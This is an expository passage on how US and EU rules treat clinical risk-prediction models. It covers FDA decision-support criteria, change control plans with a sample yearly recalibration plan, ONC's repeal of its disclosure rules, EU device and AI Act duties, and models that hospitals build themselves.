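A locked model gives the same output for the same record until its maker releases a new version. The argument for locking is that test results apply only to the version tested, and an update can make a model worse, as happened when Schnellinger and colleagues refit their lung transplant model.

The argument against locking a model is that patients and treatments keep changing. For example, EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated deaths in British heart surgery over time.

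Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of update. Recalibration can do little harm if the hospital has recorded enough deaths to fit it, whereas a full refit can raise or lower any patient's predicted risk. Regulators therefore have to decide which changes need a new review and who must detect when a model has become outdated.

### When a risk score is a medical device in the United States

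In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
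- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January, according to Chen (2026) in *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide*. The guidance keeps many existing policies, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a cut in regulation. The guidance is not binding. The law firm Katten, in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, expects software to fall outside device rules if it uses ordinary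 clinical information, offers options and makes its reasoning clear.

The FDA's guidance on urgent decisions is confusing. One of the 2022 guidance's four conditions for meeting the third criterion was that the software must not support time-critical decisions. The 2026 version drops that condition. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns against reading this as an exemption, because several examples in the guidance still class time-critical software as a device, including software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. National Law Review, a legal news site, also found the old position in at least one place and thought the FDA may have left it there by mistake.

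Regulators seem to be more lenient with software that predicts longer-term risks. National Law Review cites software that estimates longer-term mortality after a lung transplant, which apparently falls under a more lenient policy on software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one recommendation is appropriate.

The table applies these criteria to the kinds of model described in earlier sections. The middle column is an interpretation, not an FDA ruling.

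| Model and use | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for death or sepsis within 24 hours | Device | Staff must act at once |
| Death in hospital, from 48 hours of intensive-care vital signs | Probably a device | Repeated bedside measurements may count as a pattern of signals |
| Readmission risk at discharge, from codes and laboratory results, with reasons shown | Probably not a device | Ordinary records, and time to review them |
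| The same readmission risk with no explanation | Probably a device | The doctor cannot check its basis |
| Admission risks added up to plan beds | Not a device | The Cures Act separately excludes administrative software |

The last three rows could describe the same model. Its status depends on what the maker intends it for and what it shows the doctor, so redesigning a screen could move the model into or out of FDA oversight even if its predictions stay the same.

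### Change control plans

If a model is a medical device, its maker may need a new FDA authorisation for each significant change. Since December 2022 the law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without another marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), updates a version from December 2024.

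A plan has three parts, as Vecchione summarises in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the scores the new version must reach. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

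Under a predetermined change control plan, a model can change, but only in ways that the FDA has reviewed, and each new version has to pass a test that the maker fixed in advance. The weakness is that the maker has to foresee the change. A plan could probably have covered the move to ICD-10, which the government announced years ahead, by naming the translation tables to use, but nobody in 2018 would have written a plan for COVID-19.

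### A plan for yearly recalibration

The following sketch is for the invented mortality model from the previous section, which predicts 80 deaths a month among 2,000 admissions. A real plan would be much longer.

The maker plans a yearly update to the shift and slope that convert the model's raw risks into displayed ones. The shift may move by at most 0.5 in log-odds from the authorised version, and the slope must stay between 0.8 and 1.25. The inputs, their weights, the patients covered and the intended use stay the same. The limits must be measured from the authorised version, because five yearly shifts of −0.5, each measured from the year before, would cut every patient's odds to 8% of their original value.

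Under the protocol, the maker fits the two numbers on nine months of admissions, with about 720 deaths, and tests them on the next three months, with about 240. The new version passes if its ratio of observed to expected deaths in the test months is between 0.85 and 1.15. If nothing changes during the year, the update will still fail by chance about one year in twenty. If a new treatment cuts deaths by a quarter just as the test months begin, the update should fail, but it will pass about 7% of the time.

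The maker also computes the ratio separately for men, women and patients on ventilators. The limits for these groups are wider because a ratio based on 60 deaths is uncertain by about 25% either way. If the AUROC has fallen below a fixed floor, the maker may not treat recalibration as a repair. Staff learn the date and size of the change before it goes live, and the hospital can restore the old version.

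**Impact assessment.** The benefit of recalibration is that a displayed risk of 20% means 20% again. The main risk is that patients drop below the threshold for calling a doctor. Some of them may have a lower recorded risk only because earlier calls prevented deaths, so the maker has to examine what staff did after alerts before it accepts a lower risk. Another risk is the delay between updates. A model recalibrated every January would have used the old COVID-19 death rates for six months after British hospitals adopted dexamethasone. The plan could allow an extra recalibration whenever a control chart raises an alarm.

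A recalibration plan does not cover adding a laboratory test as an input, so the FDA may require a new submission for that change. The plan is also of limited use for a model deployed at many hospitals, unless it provides for separate recalibration at each one. Uddin and colleagues' models needed local recalibration outside Beth Israel.

### The FDA's request for comment on drift

A change control plan lets a maker update a model but does not by itself ensure that anyone notices when an update is needed. On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, with comments due by 1 December. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, quotes the agency's interest in "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift", including changes in a model's inputs and outputs. 24x7's *FDA Seeks Public Comment on Real-World AI Medical Device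 Performance* reports that the FDA named changes in clinical practice among the causes of drift. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports that the agency also asked which performance measures and time frames developers and hospitals use, and when they have human experts review a model's output.

The request set no requirements, but it shows that the FDA accepts the argument that locked models perform worse over time. Fenwick describes how the agency moved from an early idea of a special approval route for adaptive algorithms to recommendations covering a device's whole life.

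### Disclosure rules for health-record software

A second set of American rules covers predictive tools inside health-record software certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), whether or not the tools are devices. ONC's 2023 rule, HTI-1, required developers to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. According to Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation*, these fall into nine categories, including performance measures and a schedule for continued validation. Since 1 January 2025, developers have had to keep these facts and their methods for managing risk up to date, as Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) explains.

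ONC has repealed these duties. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, but it still fully repeals the source attributes and the risk-management requirement, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 October 2026 as the publication date and 28 December as the effective date, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The old duties remain in force until 28 December.

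ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards", that compliance was costly, and that algorithm safety falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the agency saw no evidence that the cards were clinically useful.

Most public comments opposed the repeal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. That objection is strong for drift, because a committee deciding whether to keep a readmission score needs to know which years it was trained on and when it was last tested, even if a nurse on a night shift does not. ONC's reliance on the FDA also fails for tools outside device law, which probably include many readmission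 scores. For those tools, the remaining federal rule prohibits discrimination, and a model that overstates everyone's risk by the same factor would not obviously break it.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and demand them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital buying a standard product may have little leverage.

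### Duties in the European Union

European law covers more software than American law does. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied to new devices since May 2021, lists prediction and prognosis among the purposes that make a product a medical device, and it has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main classes, and in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

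Makers must monitor their devices after sale by writing a surveillance plan, collecting performance data throughout the device's life and summarising them in a periodic safety report, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for the higher classes. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. An "incident" includes a deterioration in a device's performance, which on a plain reading covers a locked model that drifts. But a drop in calibration harms patients a little at a time, and few doctors would trace a particular death to it, so the periodic analysis is more likely than incident reports to reveal the problem.

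Makers also have to clear substantial changes with a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. This requirement favours keeping the model locked and using surveillance to detect when it needs replacing.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. Providers must actively collect and analyse performance data from the hospitals that use their systems, and the hospitals must monitor the systems and tell the provider about risks. For models that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications and need no new assessment, which resembles the FDA's change control plan. Providers must also limit feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs become its later inputs.

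None of these duties yet applies to medical devices. Under the Act as passed, they would apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

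Many of these rules address companies that sell software. In the United States, the Cures Act criteria depend on what software does, so a hospital's own readmission score can qualify for the exclusion, as a vendor's can. If the model is a device, FDA registration rules exempt licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice, but it is uncertain whether a hospital's data scientists would count. ONC required software developers to disclose facts about the tools they supplied. For a hospital's own tools, the software only had to provide a place to record the same facts.

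The discrimination rule applies to hospitals, whoever built the model. They must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule does not require them to check calibration over time.

The European device regulation lets a hospital make and use its own devices without assessment by a notified body, under several conditions. The hospital must not pass the devices to another organisation, must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and must review experience from clinical use and correct problems. In effect, the hospital has to look for drift, but the regulation sets no interval or measure for doing so. Because no notified body assesses these devices, they probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category for regulated products.

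The University of Pennsylvania and the VA each used a risk model it had built, and only Pennsylvania found its model's decline through a routine check.
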